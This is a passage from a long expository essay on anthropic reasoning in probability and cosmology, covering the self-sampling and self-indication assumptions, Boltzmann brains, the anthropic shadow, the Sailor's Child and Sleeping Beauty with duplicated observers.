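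Hartle and Srednicki called this the *selection fallacy*. The calculation would be right if someone had picked one intelligent being at random and found a human, but nobody did. Hartle and Srednicki also noted that they were both human. If each were a separate random draw, their humanity would count twice as evidence against the Jovians, which is wrong because two coauthors are not independent samples of the solar system's intelligent beings.

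Some versions of anthropic reasoning avoid this conclusion. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) notes that excluding Jovians from the reference class removes it. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), Garriga and Vilenkin showed that SIA also removes it, because the extra weight for a theory with more observers cancels the low chance of being human. FNC avoids it too, since someone with your human memories is equally likely to exist whether or not Jupiter is inhabited. Sean Carroll recommends FNC for this reason in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017).

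Hartle and Srednicki proposed using as evidence only the fact that our data exist at least once. They illustrated this with a universe that goes through N cycles, each red or blue and each with a chance p of containing an observer. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in the other only some are. An observer who sees red gives each theory the likelihood 1 − (1 − p)^R, where R is the number of red cycles in that theory. If observers are so rare that there is probably only one, and 1 cycle in 100 is red in the second theory, seeing red favours the all-red theory by 100 to 1. If both theories have a great many red cycles, the likelihoods are both about 1, and seeing red is no evidence for either. Hartle and Srednicki accepted this consequence, which Bostrom considered absurd.

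*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) contains an objection to reading their formula as the probability that "we exist and observe red". Suppose observers are almost certain to exist in every cycle, and 1 cycle in 1,000 is red. The formula then gives a probability of almost one for red and, by symmetry, for blue. We can't see both, so these probabilities should not add up to more than one. They make sense only as the probabilities that *somebody* sees red and that *somebody* sees blue.

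### Choosing at random among your copies

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) gives the most detailed recent defence of random selection. It uses the narrowest possible reference class, which contains only observers in the same *subjective state* as you. An observer's subjective state is everything she believes at a given moment about herself and her surroundings, whether true or false. The observers in your class are your copies in the sense used here.

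Under their *Principle of Self-Locating Indifference*, you imagine a long list of the universes a theory allows, with more probable ones appearing more often. You then make predictions as if you were picked at random from all the observers on the list who share your subjective state.

In the temperature example, you apply the principle just before you read the instrument. Almost all of your copies are about to see 2.7 kelvin if the 2.7 kelvin theory is true, but only about one in a billion is if the 3.1 kelvin theory is true. A reading of 2.7 kelvin therefore favours the first theory by roughly a billion to one. This ratio depends on the share of copies that see 2.7 kelvin, not on whether at least one does, so it is the same for a thousand copies as for 10^1000.

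Once you remember the reading, all your copies remember it too, so it can no longer distinguish the theories. To weigh evidence that is already known, Azhar and colleagues suggest imagining the state of knowledge just before it was discovered. They concede that hindsight makes it hard to choose fair prior probabilities for that moment.

Their main argument for the principle is that following it maximizes the expected share of observers who reach correct conclusions. In an illustration they borrow from Vilenkin, everyone at a conference wears a hat, 80% of the hats are white, and nobody can see their own. If everyone assumes they are typical and bets on white, 80% win, compared with about half if everyone bets at random. After twenty conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white would be ahead.

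Azhar and colleagues then apply this to measurement. Many copies measure the same quantity with an error of about 1%. Some treat their result as typical, while others assume that observers like them get results 10% too high and correct for it. If the theory is right, 95% of the first group get an estimate within 2% of the true value, compared with about 3 in 10^15 of the second group.

This is a strong argument against assuming that we are atypical in some particular way. Hartle and Srednicki had moved towards such assumptions by 2010. Azhar and colleagues report that the pair described their earlier method that year as "not effective for discriminating between theories in a very large universe". Hartle and Srednicki proposed to test each theory together with an assumed set of probabilities for which copy we are. But if you can choose those probabilities freely, you can make almost any theory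 fit by supposing that we are among the few observers who see what the theory predicts is rare. Azhar had been more sceptical of typicality in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), where he argued that assuming it may not give our observations their highest likelihood.

### Should universes with more copies get more weight?

The hats argument assumes that you know which universe is real. If you don't, the principle gives extra weight to universes with more copies of you:

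probability that you are in a universe ∝ probability of that universe × number of your copies in it

In an example from Azhar and colleagues, a theory allows two universes, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The first contains one copy of you, who is about to have a heart attack. The second contains two copies, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. Weighting each universe by its probability times its number of copies gives 1/3 × 1 for the first and 2/3 × 2 for the second, a total of 5/3. Copies about to have heart attacks account for 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 of this, so your risk is 1 ÷ 5/3, or 60%. If you weighted the universes by probability alone, your risk would be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%.

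The aim of maximising the share of correct observers doesn't determine which of these figures to use. Pooling the copies from every universe on the list gives 60%, while finding the share within each universe and then averaging gives 67%. Pooling corresponds to the answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, and averaging to 1/2.

Azhar and colleagues therefore give a separate argument for the weighting. Suppose two universes are equally likely, one with a million copies of you and the other with one. Someone outside the universe numbers the copies and tells you that you are number 1. Each universe contains exactly one number 1, so you should consider the two equally likely. But in the larger universe, you were equally likely to have any of a million numbers. Adding up those possibilities makes the larger universe a million times as probable before you learn your number.

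The disputed step is the assumption that the universes are equally likely once you know your number. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty, would reject it. On his view, Beauty should raise her probability of heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Neal finds this ridiculous, because the coin may not have landed yet and she has no special knowledge of it. The argument is persuasive only to people who agree with Neal on this point.

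Azhar and colleagues say that the weighting doesn't commit them to SIA, because they apply it only among universes that the same theory allows, not between theories. This restriction is awkward. If a single theory leaves it to chance whether the universe has a million copies of you or one, the larger universe gets a million times the weight. But if two equally plausible rival theories each predict one of those universes, the larger one gets no extra weight.

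### The Jovians again

Azhar and colleagues agree that the conclusion about Jupiter is absurd but deny that their principle leads to it. We know we are not Jovians, so Jovians don't share our subjective state and are not in the reference class. The parable also contains no new observation, only a choice of prior probabilities.

They replace it with a story in which both are present. On theory A, the Earth has 100 million ordinary people and 100 billion who carry a "jovian gene". On theory B, there are only the 100 million ordinary people. The gene has no visible effects and no test exists for it, so nobody knows whether they carry it. You catch a disease and take a drug that cures carriers in three days but gives everyone else a painful rash for a month. You get the rash. This had a probability of 1/1,001 on theory A and 1 on theory B, so the evidence favours B by 1,001 to 1. It seems reasonable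 here to conclude that the carriers probably don't exist.

The reply shows that random selection is sensible among people who can't tell which group they belong to. But the strength of the conclusion depends on how you compare theories with different populations. Someone who accepts SIA would favour theory A by 1,001 to 1 before taking the drug, because it has 1,001 times as many people, and would give the two theories even odds after getting the rash.

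Azhar and colleagues also answer the objection that nobody selected us at random. In their thought experiment, scientists make five identical clones of a sleeping person and put them in rooms numbered in order of creation. Each clone also gets a number from 1 to 5 by a random process. The clones know neither number. If they bet on both, one in five wins each bet, and no record of the results would let them work out which number was the random one. So it makes no practical difference whether a random process was used. Equal probabilities are justified because each clone has no reason to favour one number over another.

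### When freak observers are the majority

Bostrom's solution and the indifference principle both assume that freak observers are rare, but in some cosmological models they are common. If the present accelerating expansion continues forever, space will become almost empty, but random fluctuations in it will occasionally produce a brain, which cosmologists call a *Boltzmann brain*. Given unlimited time, Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber observers who evolved on planets. A random copy of you would then almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain with false memories, about to dissolve.

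Your continued existence doesn't refute this, because a Boltzmann brain could have a false memory of having lasted until now. Azhar and colleagues conclude that evidence cannot rule such theories out. They still reject these theories because, if one were true, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains and unable to do science, including the science that led to the theory. Carroll similarly argued that such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". This is a reason not to work with these theories, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

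### Existence and gravity

All these solutions concern what we observe, but a similar argument applies to the fact that we exist. If life must arise somewhere in an infinite universe, our existence seems to be no evidence of how easily life arises.

Armstrong replied to this in a 2021 post, *Anthropics in infinite universes*, by applying the same reasoning to gravity instead of life. In an infinite universe without gravity, objects would still appear to attract each other somewhere by chance, so our observation of gravity would be no evidence about whether it exists. Nobody accepts this, and Armstrong argues that we should not accept the same reasoning about life. For both questions, he suggests counting the observers within a larger and larger sphere and seeing what their proportions tend towards.

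The comparison shows that infinity alone cannot make our existence uninformative. If we could ignore one piece of evidence because it happens somewhere, we could ignore all evidence for the same reason. However, a supporter of SSA can still treat gravity and our existence differently. In a world without gravity, most observers would notice that things don't fall, so seeing gravity is informative, but no observer in any world finds that they don't exist. On SSA, this selection effect makes our existence uninformative in an infinite universe, and infinity only ensures that there are observers. On SIA, our existence is evidence like any other, so the parallel with gravity holds.

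## How should someone reason when there is only one copy of them?

Armstrong says that when there is only one copy of someone, they should use Bayes' rule in the ordinary way and treat the fact that they exist or have survived as evidence like any other. SIA gives the same result in these cases, and the proof is short.

Since the choice of reference class doesn't affect the results of SIA, you can shrink the class until it contains only your exact copies. Each theory's weight is then its prior probability times the number of copies of you that it leads you to expect. If there is never more than one copy, that expected number is

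0 × P(no copy) + 1 × P(one copy) = P(you exist)

and the weight becomes

prior probability of the theory × probability that you exist if the theory is true

This is Bayes' rule with "I exist" as the evidence. An outsider who asked whether you exist and learned that you do would make the same update.

The proof shows that SIA and ordinary updating agree, but not that either is right. Supporters of SSA think that both can give our existence too much weight as evidence, and some people think that surviving a danger tells you nothing about how dangerous it was. Armstrong argues mostly against views like these.

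### Does surviving a danger tell you anything about it?

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair, to land heads 3/4 of the time, or to land tails 3/4 of the time. Someone tosses it and you see tails. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/3 that the coin is fair, 1/6 that it favours heads and 1/2 that it favours tails, so the chance of tails on the next toss is 7/12.

Now you learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have been poisoned and you would have died before seeing the coin. Armstrong sees no reason to change any of these numbers. You could in principle check them by putting many people through the experiment and having the survivors toss their coins again. About 7/12 of the new tosses would land tails. The same holds if there is no cake and the experimenter creates you only if the coin lands tails.

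People often reason differently about real dangers. Suppose the Cold War had either a 10% or a 50% chance of ending in human extinction, and the two figures seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of survival was 0.9 if the lower figure was right and 0.5 if the higher one was, so by Bayes' rule our survival shifts the odds from even to 9 to 5 in favour of the lower risk. The usual objection is that nobody would be left to notice an extinction, so perhaps the risk was high and we were lucky.

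Armstrong replies that Bayes' rule already allows for luck. If you roll five sixes in a row, you may have been lucky with a fair die or lucky enough to pick up a loaded one, and the rule determines how probable each explanation is. The objection assigns a higher probability to luck in a dangerous world than the rule does, only because the bad outcome would have been death. Armstrong calls any departure of this kind a non-Bayesian anthropic update.

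Some researchers have defended such departures under the name *anthropic shadow*, meaning the set of past catastrophes that we could not have lived to observe. Thomas (2024) quotes several of them in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and argues against them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2010 that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, Earth's survival for that long isn't enough to reject, with 99% confidence, even the theory that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years.

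The standard defences of Bayes' rule are awkward here. The Dutch book argument shows that people who break the rule will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose them money, but in outcomes where you died, there is no "you" to lose anything. Another defence shows that anyone who breaks the rule has less accurate beliefs than some other agent, however things turn out. Armstrong thinks this one survives, but puts both aside because they don't address the main reason death should make no difference.

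### Three roads through a wood

A traveller reaches a fork in a wood, takes road A and comes out safely. A friend later mentions that one of the two roads had a deadly booby trap on it. The traveller concludes that it was road B, since a trap on road A would have killed them. If the friend had mentioned a roadblock instead, the traveller would still conclude that it was on road B, since a roadblock on road A would have stopped them. And if the friend had said that one road was fluorescent pink, the traveller would conclude that it was road B, since they don't remember a pink road.

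The cases could differ only if the traveller were unsure whether anyone had tampered with the roads. Suppose the traveller knows there was a 1/2 chance that someone had tampered with one road, picked at random. The probability of meeting nothing unusual on road A was 1/2 if there was tampering and 1 if there wasn't, so the probability of tampering falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Nobody would dispute this if the tampering were pink paint. But if it were a booby trap, someone who refuses to count survival as evidence would have to leave the probability at 1/2.

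Armstrong's argument against this depends on timing. The traveller sets off at 8:00 and would leave an untampered road at 12:00. On the tampered road, the traveller hits the roadblock, sees the paint or sets off the trap at 10:00, and the trap takes a little time to kill. So at 10:00 the traveller is alive on either road and knows whether it is the tampered one. There is therefore no reason to depart from Bayes' rule in any of the three cases, and the right answer at that moment is 1/3. Between 10:00 and 12:00, a traveller on the safe road learns nothing more about the tampering, and the only other event is the death of someone who, as things turned out, never existed.

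### From the missile crisis to the origin of life

This argument covers dangers in your own lifetime, and Armstrong uses the Cuban missile crisis to extend it further back. On 27 October 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov stopped his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo, and probably prevented a nuclear war. If the torpedo had been fired, some people would still have been alive on 28 October and would have known that the war had begun. Those people are like the traveller at 10:00. The real people who woke up on 28 October to find no war should have updated by Bayes' rule.

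You may have met some of these older people. Aumann's agreement theorem states that two rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about a probability, even if they started with different evidence. It applies here because neither of you doubts which person you are. An ideally rational witness to the crisis would have updated in the ordinary way, so you should too. If your priors differ, you can apply the witness's likelihood ratios to your own prior, as long as neither of you rules out something that the other thinks possible.

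Each generation can pass the argument back to the one before, as far as the first creature capable of reasoning. The argument can't reach the origin of life this way, because if life had never begun there would have been no witness. Armstrong therefore imagines a machine in orbit around the early Earth that records events and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. The machine would exist whether or not life arose below. If it produces the same estimates as a rational observer, then disagreeing with its estimates makes no more sense than disagreeing with the observer's.

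Armstrong then simplifies the machine. You can use your own prior, so it only needs to supply likelihood ratios. You can work those out yourself, so it only needs to supply a tape of its observations. Nobody needs to have made the tape, because the young Earth left traces. Some may survive in the structure of the solar system, or in light that left Earth at the time and that a black hole has since bent back towards us. Almost all of this information is probably lost, but there is some chance of recovering it.

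The whole chain needs roughly these assumptions:

1. How a counterfactual version of you would have died, and whether they would have seen it coming, makes no difference to your probabilities.
2. It makes no difference whether you learn that an outcome would have killed you before or after you receive your other evidence.
3. You should not disagree with a rational witness who would have been alive either way, even a hypothetical one.
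4. You should not disagree with a machine that gives the same estimates as such a witness.
5. It is enough that the machine, or a record like its tape, could exist.

### What it costs to deny the main assumption

Armstrong thinks the argument depends most on the first assumption. Without it, the argument covers only traps that give their victims time to notice, and most catastrophes do not give them that time.

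But if you count survival as evidence only when the other version of you would have known they were about to die, your beliefs will depend on strange facts. If a detective reports that the trap on the other road would have been barely visible from the last bend, you would have to change your estimate of how dangerous the world is, even though the report has no bearing on how often people set traps. You would also have to change it if you learned that neurons keep their connections for a trillionth of a second in an explosion, since a dying brain might then have had time to draw a conclusion.

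A slow poison causes similar trouble. If it would have taken five days to kill you, you would use the ordinary odds for five days and then switch to different ones at the hour you would have died. The quality of the medical care you would have received would become relevant evidence.

Choosing a sharp rule wouldn't avoid these results. If the counterfactual person had to live for at least a minute after the trap goes off, a death after 59 seconds and one after 61 would require different beliefs about the safety of the roads, for no apparent reason. The post *Anthropics over-simplified* applies the same principle to planets. If two theories both make Earth the only inhabited planet within reach, our existence doesn't favour either, even if under one of them the others are empty because a disaster regularly destroys the conditions for life.

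The fifth assumption has a similar defence. If the mere possibility of a machine were not enough, your estimate of how easily life begins would depend on whether an alien probe happened to pass the early Earth.

### Would the onlooker update in the ordinary way?

Together, these assumptions support the claim that a survivor and an onlooker should agree, but they don't show that the onlooker should update in the ordinary way. Armstrong assumes that the onlooker should, though SSA gives a reason to doubt it.

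SSA gives the same answer as Bayes' rule about the roads, because the traveller has already been born when they reach the fork, and the same number of people ever live whichever road they take. The two can disagree when an event decides how many people will exist. Suppose a fair coin creates 100 people if it lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. Before you know which person you are, SSA gives each result a probability of 1/2. If you then learn that you are Jacob, who exists in either case, SSA favours tails by 10 to 1, just as seeing the number 1 on the wall favoured the world with a single room.

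Thomas points out that you can match your beliefs to a coin's known chances before you learn who you are or afterwards, but not always both. He thinks you should do it afterwards, in the ordinary situation where you know your own name. Otherwise, you could not give a fair coin even odds without first finding out how its result would affect the number of people in the world. For someone with no idea who, where or when they are, he would "let the chips fall where they may". He expects this premise to be controversial, and it is the one that a supporter of SSA should attack. A critic who rejects it can accept everything Armstrong argues about witnesses and conclude that the witnesses should depart from Bayes' rule as well.

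Given this premise, Thomas can make the argument without a machine. He imagines Jack, who belongs to the latest generation on an Earth threatened by supervolcanoes, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both know the full record of eruptions on Earth. If one of those eruptions had caused extinction, Jack would not exist but Jill would. Their knowledge differs only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Given what they both know, each could be either Jack or Jill whatever the true rate of eruptions, so learning which one they are is no evidence about the rate. So if Jill should trust the record as a guide to the rate, Jack should too.

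The example also shows where the idea of a shadow came from. Suppose that each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life, and that the chance of an eruption in each generation is 1/2 on a violent Earth and 1/11 on a quiet one. In violent-Earth histories without a fatal eruption, only about 1 generation in 11 had an eruption, so the record understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues reached this figure and warned that historical records mislead us.

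Suppose that Jack looks back over eleven generations and finds one eruption. Life had a 0.14% chance of lasting that long on the violent Earth and a 39% chance on the quiet one, which favours the quiet Earth by about 281 to 1. Given that life lasted, a record with exactly one eruption favours the violent Earth by about 3.9 to 1, and the warning is based only on this second ratio. Combining the two gives odds of about 72 to 1 for the quiet Earth, where the true eruption rate matches the record.

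### One planet with life, and three different priors

Armstrong argues that in single-copy problems SIA, though known for favouring crowded universes, favours theories on which you are likely to exist, and that its effect on how many others you should expect depends on the prior. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and all you learn is that life exists on yours.

On the first prior, there is a 1/2 chance that every planet has life and a 1/2 chance that only one does, which could be any of the trillion. Your planet was certain to have life in the first case and had a one in a trillion chance in the second. Learning that it has life therefore moves the odds in favor of life on every planet from even to a trillion to one, and raises the expected number of inhabited planets from about half a trillion to about a trillion.

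On the second prior, each planet has life with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so learning that your own planet has life doesn't change the probability for any other. The expected number of planets with life rises from 500 billion to 500 billion and one half.

The third prior again gives two theories equal probability. On the first, life arises on every planet with oxygen and water, and there are a million such planets. On the second, life arises on a random tenth of all planets, whatever their conditions, so 100 billion planets have life. Your planet has oxygen and water, so life on it was certain on the first theory and had a 1 in 10 chance on the second. The update therefore favours the first theory by 10 to 1, even though it has fewer inhabited planets.

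| Prior | Expected inhabited planets before | Expected inhabited planets after |
|---|---|---|
| Life everywhere, or on one planet | about 500 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Each planet independent | 500 billion | 500 billion and one half |
| Life on a million suitable planets, or on a random tenth of all planets | about 50 billion | about 9 billion |

Armstrong considers the first prior devious. "Life is everywhere" is one possibility, while "life is on one planet" covers a trillion, one for each planet. Splitting the probability evenly between the two hypotheses therefore gives "life is everywhere" a trillion times as much weight as life on only one particular planet. Armstrong attributes the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment in which SIA seems to settle a scientific question without any experiments, to priors like this.

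The criticism goes a little too far, because planets share the same chemistry and we don't know how easily it produces life. What happens on one planet is therefore evidence about the others. Suppose that every planet has the same unknown chance of life, and that you spread your belief evenly over the powers of ten between one in a trillion and one. You would initially expect about 36 billion inhabited planets, and after learning that your own has life you would expect about 500 billion. The expected number rises fourteenfold even though this prior doesn't single out any extreme theory. Armstrong accepts that many priors between the first and the second are reasonable, and that the best choice depends on how strongly the planets are connected.

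You can also recover SSA through the priors, by dividing the prior probability of each fully specified world by the number of observers in it, discarding worlds with none, and then updating by Bayes' rule. With the first prior, the world with life everywhere loses a factor of a trillion, which exactly cancels the update and leaves the odds even. The Doomsday argument returns in the same way. Armstrong's comment is "use weird priors, get weird results", but the roads and the machine can't rule out such a prior, since they concern only updates. The strongest objection comes from cases with known chances. In the coin example, such a prior would make you ten times as confident in tails before the toss. The objection is weaker for rival theories about the origin of life, which don't come with known chances.

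Even ordinary priors can cause trouble. If wars and epidemics have come in every size except those that would have ended the world, the record fits a theory that something prevents the worst ones. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, a post that criticises the anthropic shadow, calls such theories "anthropic angels" and recommends normal Bayesian updating with priors that avoid them.

Other evidence usually matters more than these anthropic considerations. An update of a trillion trillion trillion to one is only about 120 bits of information, less than a short paragraph of text contains, and people have observed far more than that about the universe.

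### Finding the sailor's child, and having the child brought to you

An observer who learns that you exist may update differently from you, depending on how they found out. Armstrong illustrates this with the Sailor's Child. A sailor tosses a coin and has one child on Heads, in either Amsterdam or Boston, or one in each city on Tails.

Suppose you go to Amsterdam and find a child of his there. You should give Tails a probability of 2/3, as the child does, because you were twice as likely to find a child there on Tails as on Heads.

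Suppose that someone else searches both cities and brings you one of the sailor's children, who turns out to be from Amsterdam. You were bound to be shown a child whichever way the coin landed, and the child was equally likely to be from either city, so your probability of Tails stays at 1/2. The child will agree once they know how they were chosen. They started at 2/3 for Tails, but an only child was certain to be brought to you, while a child with a sibling had a 1/2 chance, so their probability of Tails falls to 1/2.

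Thomas describes the same trap in medicine. If a researcher seeks out ten people who have reached the age of 100 on a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence for the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the same diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. The two cases differ only in how the people were chosen. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that this kind of selection is not special to observers, and that the same reasoning applies to any set of things that a selection process might have picked out.

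SIA and SSA differ partly over which of these cases your own existence resembles. Under SIA, it is like the trip to Amsterdam, where the question was whether there is a child in this particular place. Under SSA, with the sailor's children as the reference class, it is like the case of the child who was brought to you. The trip seems the better model, because nobody found you by looking for one of the sailor's children. SSA also gives about 2/3 for Tails if the reference class includes everyone in the world, since one extra child then hardly affects your chance of being any particular person.

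Neal tests the answer by considering the child's mother. She has all the child's information and would have existed whatever the sailor did, so her position is like that of Armstrong's older witness. She also gives Tails a probability of 2/3, without needing to consider which child she might have been. If she and her child learn that the guidebook lists her city first, then the child's birth was certain however the coin landed, and both should return to 1/2.

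### When Bayes, SIA and FNC agree

Neal reaches the same answers with FNC. He says FNC must match SSA and SIA combined if every theory you are comparing makes it improbable that anyone with your memories exists.

Together, SSA and SIA weight a theory by the expected number of people with your memories, while FNC weights it by the probability that there is at least one. The two weights are almost equal when the expected number is small and differ more as it grows. In each row of the table, theory A predicts 100 times as many people with your memories as theory B.

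| Expected number on theory A | Expected number on theory B | SSA and SIA combined favour A by | FNC favours A by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 64 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the second row, theory B meets the condition but theory A doesn't, so the match fails. The condition therefore has to hold for every theory being compared. It does hold for any theory about the observable universe alone, which is far too small for a duplicate to be likely.

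Neal's condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the Sailor's Child, your birth had a probability of 1 on Tails and 1/2 on Heads, neither of which is small, but the rules still agree because no outcome produces two of you. The chance of a second copy is what makes them differ, so Armstrong's requirement that no possible world contain more than one is also sufficient. Neal's condition is easier to check, because you can use a rough estimate and don't have to show that a second copy is impossible. Both conditions fail if one of the theories being compared says that space is infinite.

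## What goes wrong when copies exist inside the region?

SIA, FNC and ordinary updating can disagree when a region contains copies, and no choice of rule removes the difficulty. Armstrong proved that when one person becomes two, their probabilities must lack at least one property that people normally take for granted in other cases.

Sleeping Beauty is the older form of the puzzle. Beauty wakes on Monday if the coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, and she cannot tell the wakings apart. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, sets out the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that she should give heads a probability of 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers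 need not toss the coin until Monday evening. The three possible wakings are therefore equally probable, and only one follows heads.

People who answer 1/2, known as halfers, reply that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking tells her nothing. They disagree about what she should think if she is then told it is Monday. Standard halfers follow Lewis and raise the probability of heads to 2/3, a step Neal found ridiculous. Double halfers stay at 1/2, which conflicts with ordinary conditional probability. If "heads and Monday" has probability 1/2, and heads and tails are equally likely on Monday, then "tails and Monday" also has probability 1/2, so Tuesday must have probability zero. Most double halfers respond by redefining conditional probability.

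One such proposal, the Halfer Rule, updates beliefs about the world on only the non-indexical part of the evidence. Conitzer (2016), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues that it violates the Reflection Principle, which is roughly that you should already hold any belief you know you will rationally come to hold. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens, and sees a different fair coin each day. If she sees heads, her non-indexical evidence is that at least one coin landed heads, so the chance that the two coins match is 1/3. The chance is also 1/3 if she sees tails. Before looking, she would therefore put the chance of a match at 1/2 while knowing that she was about to put it at 1/3.

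The dispute continues. Ackermans's *Sleeping Beauty* (2024) offers a new argument for 1/3 that is meant to block every earlier halfer reply.

### Duplicating Beauty instead of drugging her

Armstrong replaces the drug with the overnight duplication described earlier, so that the puzzle can't be blamed on amnesia, which is a kind of irrationality. He calls this version Duplicates Sleeping Beauty. Beauty wakes on Monday in Room 1 if the coin lands heads, or as two people in Rooms 1 and 2 if it lands tails. She always knows what day it is, but doesn't learn her room number until Tuesday.

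Armstrong asks for two things:

- **Simple Bayes.** If no possible world contains more than one agent with your history, multiply the prior probability of each world by the chance that it contains an agent with that history, then rescale.
- **The averaging condition**, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Your probability now must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each.

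On Sunday there is one Beauty in either world, so simple Bayes applies and gives tails a probability of 1/2. It applies again on Tuesday. Exactly one Beauty is in Room 1 whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of tails is still 1/2 for her. Room 2 is occupied only after tails, so tails is certain there.

Now let r be the probability, before she learns her room, that she will find herself in Room 2. The average of her possible Tuesday probabilities for tails is

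(1 − r) × 1/2 + r × 1 = 1/2 + r/2

This equals her Sunday probability of 1/2 only if r is zero, but r can't be zero because Beauty may well end up in Room 2. No choice of probability for Monday removes the mismatch.

*Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* derives the contradiction from the law of total probability and identifies its source. For an outsider, the probability that somebody sees "Room 1" is 1 and the probability that somebody sees "Room 2" is 1/2. These can add up to 1.5 because both can happen. But each Beauty will see exactly one number, so her own probabilities must add up to 1. The contradiction arises because simple Bayes uses the outsider's probabilities where the averaging condition requires Beauty's own.

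Each rule therefore has a drawback. The table shows the probability of tails. In the SSA row, the reference class is the Beauties who exist in a given world.

| Rule | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday, Room 1 | Tuesday, Room 2 | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | Averaging, Sunday to Monday |
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | Simple Bayes in Room 1 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Averaging, Monday to Tuesday |
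| SIA applied to whole future histories | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | Simple Bayes on Sunday |

In the last row, Beauty favours tails by 2 to 1 before anyone has tossed the fair coin, because tails leads to two complete life histories and heads leads to one.

### How bad is each failure?

Armstrong prefers SIA because its failure occurs exactly where the duplication does and its probabilities behave normally from Monday onwards. But the failure has a strange consequence. If Beauty can choose on Sunday how many copies the researchers will make on tails, she can choose a billion, knowing that on Monday she will be almost certain the coin landed tails.

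SSA gives people a similar power over past events. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes someone who is the only copy if a coin landed heads and the last of several if it landed tails. Pulling a lever will create more copies later, but only if the coin landed heads. Suppose tails made ten copies and the lever would add 99. Under SSA, the person favours heads by 10 to 1 before deciding to pull the lever and tails by 10 to 1 afterwards, though the coin landed long ago.

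SSA's answer in Room 1, a probability of 1/3 for tails, is also awkward. If the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times, a Beauty will wake in Room 1 every time, about 500 times after tails. If all of them say 1/3, they are badly calibrated as a group. One reader defended 1/3 by treating each run as if it randomly assigned a single person, who lands in Room 1 after heads in half the runs, in Room 1 after tails in a quarter, and in Room 2 in the remaining quarter. This reasoning is correct if there is a fact about which of the two Beauties the sleeper became. Physically there seems to be no such fact, since both continue from her in the same way.

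### Objections to the impossibility result

Several readers thought that Beauty is entitled to change her mind on Monday because she has lost some knowledge she had on Sunday, namely which person she is. Armstrong replied with a case that has no copies. Someone in Room 1 goes to sleep and wakes in a room picked at random. She no longer knows where she is, but her probabilities still average out correctly, because she knew beforehand that she would lose this knowledge and could allow for it.

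Another reader compared Beauty to Rory, who has a 3/4 chance of dying before she can see the coin if it lands heads. Rory gives tails a probability of 1/2 today but expects to give it 80% if she survives. This is consistent because she might die and make no observation. Her chance of surviving is 5/8, and 5/8 of 80% is 50%, which matches her probability today. Beauty can't do the same because she is certain to wake.

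Suppose that on heads the researchers also make a copy of Beauty and destroy it before it wakes. Waking is then evidence that Beauty is not the destroyed copy, and every serious rule gives tails a probability of 2/3. Armstrong mostly shares the intuition that a copy who never wakes should make no difference, which would favour SIA, but he admits that a supporter of SSA can reverse this argument. Extra copies change SSA's answer but not SIA's, so adding the right number of them was bound to make the two agree.

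A more technical objection is that SIA doesn't break any law of probability. Eight combinations of coin, day and room can occur (two on Sunday, three on Monday and three on Tuesday), and each can have probability 1/8. These add up to 1, and they give tails a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 in Room 1 on Tuesday, as SIA does. Armstrong replied that such a list gives probabilities for where Beauty might be now, but not for what she should expect next. The objector accepted this and doubted that "what will *I* see?" has an answer when two people will be equally entitled to say "I". The result therefore matters only if you want probabilities for your own future experiences, as nearly everyone does when there is no duplication.

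The same reader argued that Beauty should violate the averaging condition, because she will lose money otherwise. On Sunday a bookmaker offers a bet that loses $6 on heads and wins $7 on tails. On Monday he offers each Beauty a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $4 on tails. Someone who gives tails probability 1/2 on both days accepts both bets. On heads she loses $6 and wins $5. On tails she wins $7, and the two Beauties lose $4 each. She loses $1 in total either way. A Beauty who gives tails 2/3 on Monday refuses the second bet.

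This works only if the two Beauties share an account or care about the same cause. If each counts only her own money, she is $3 up after tails. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, had already argued that the question to settle is which decision is right, and that the answer depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic. Accuracy has the same ambiguity. Beauty's best probability for tails on Monday is 2/3 if she wants to minimise the total squared error of all her copies, and 1/2 if she wants to minimise their average error.

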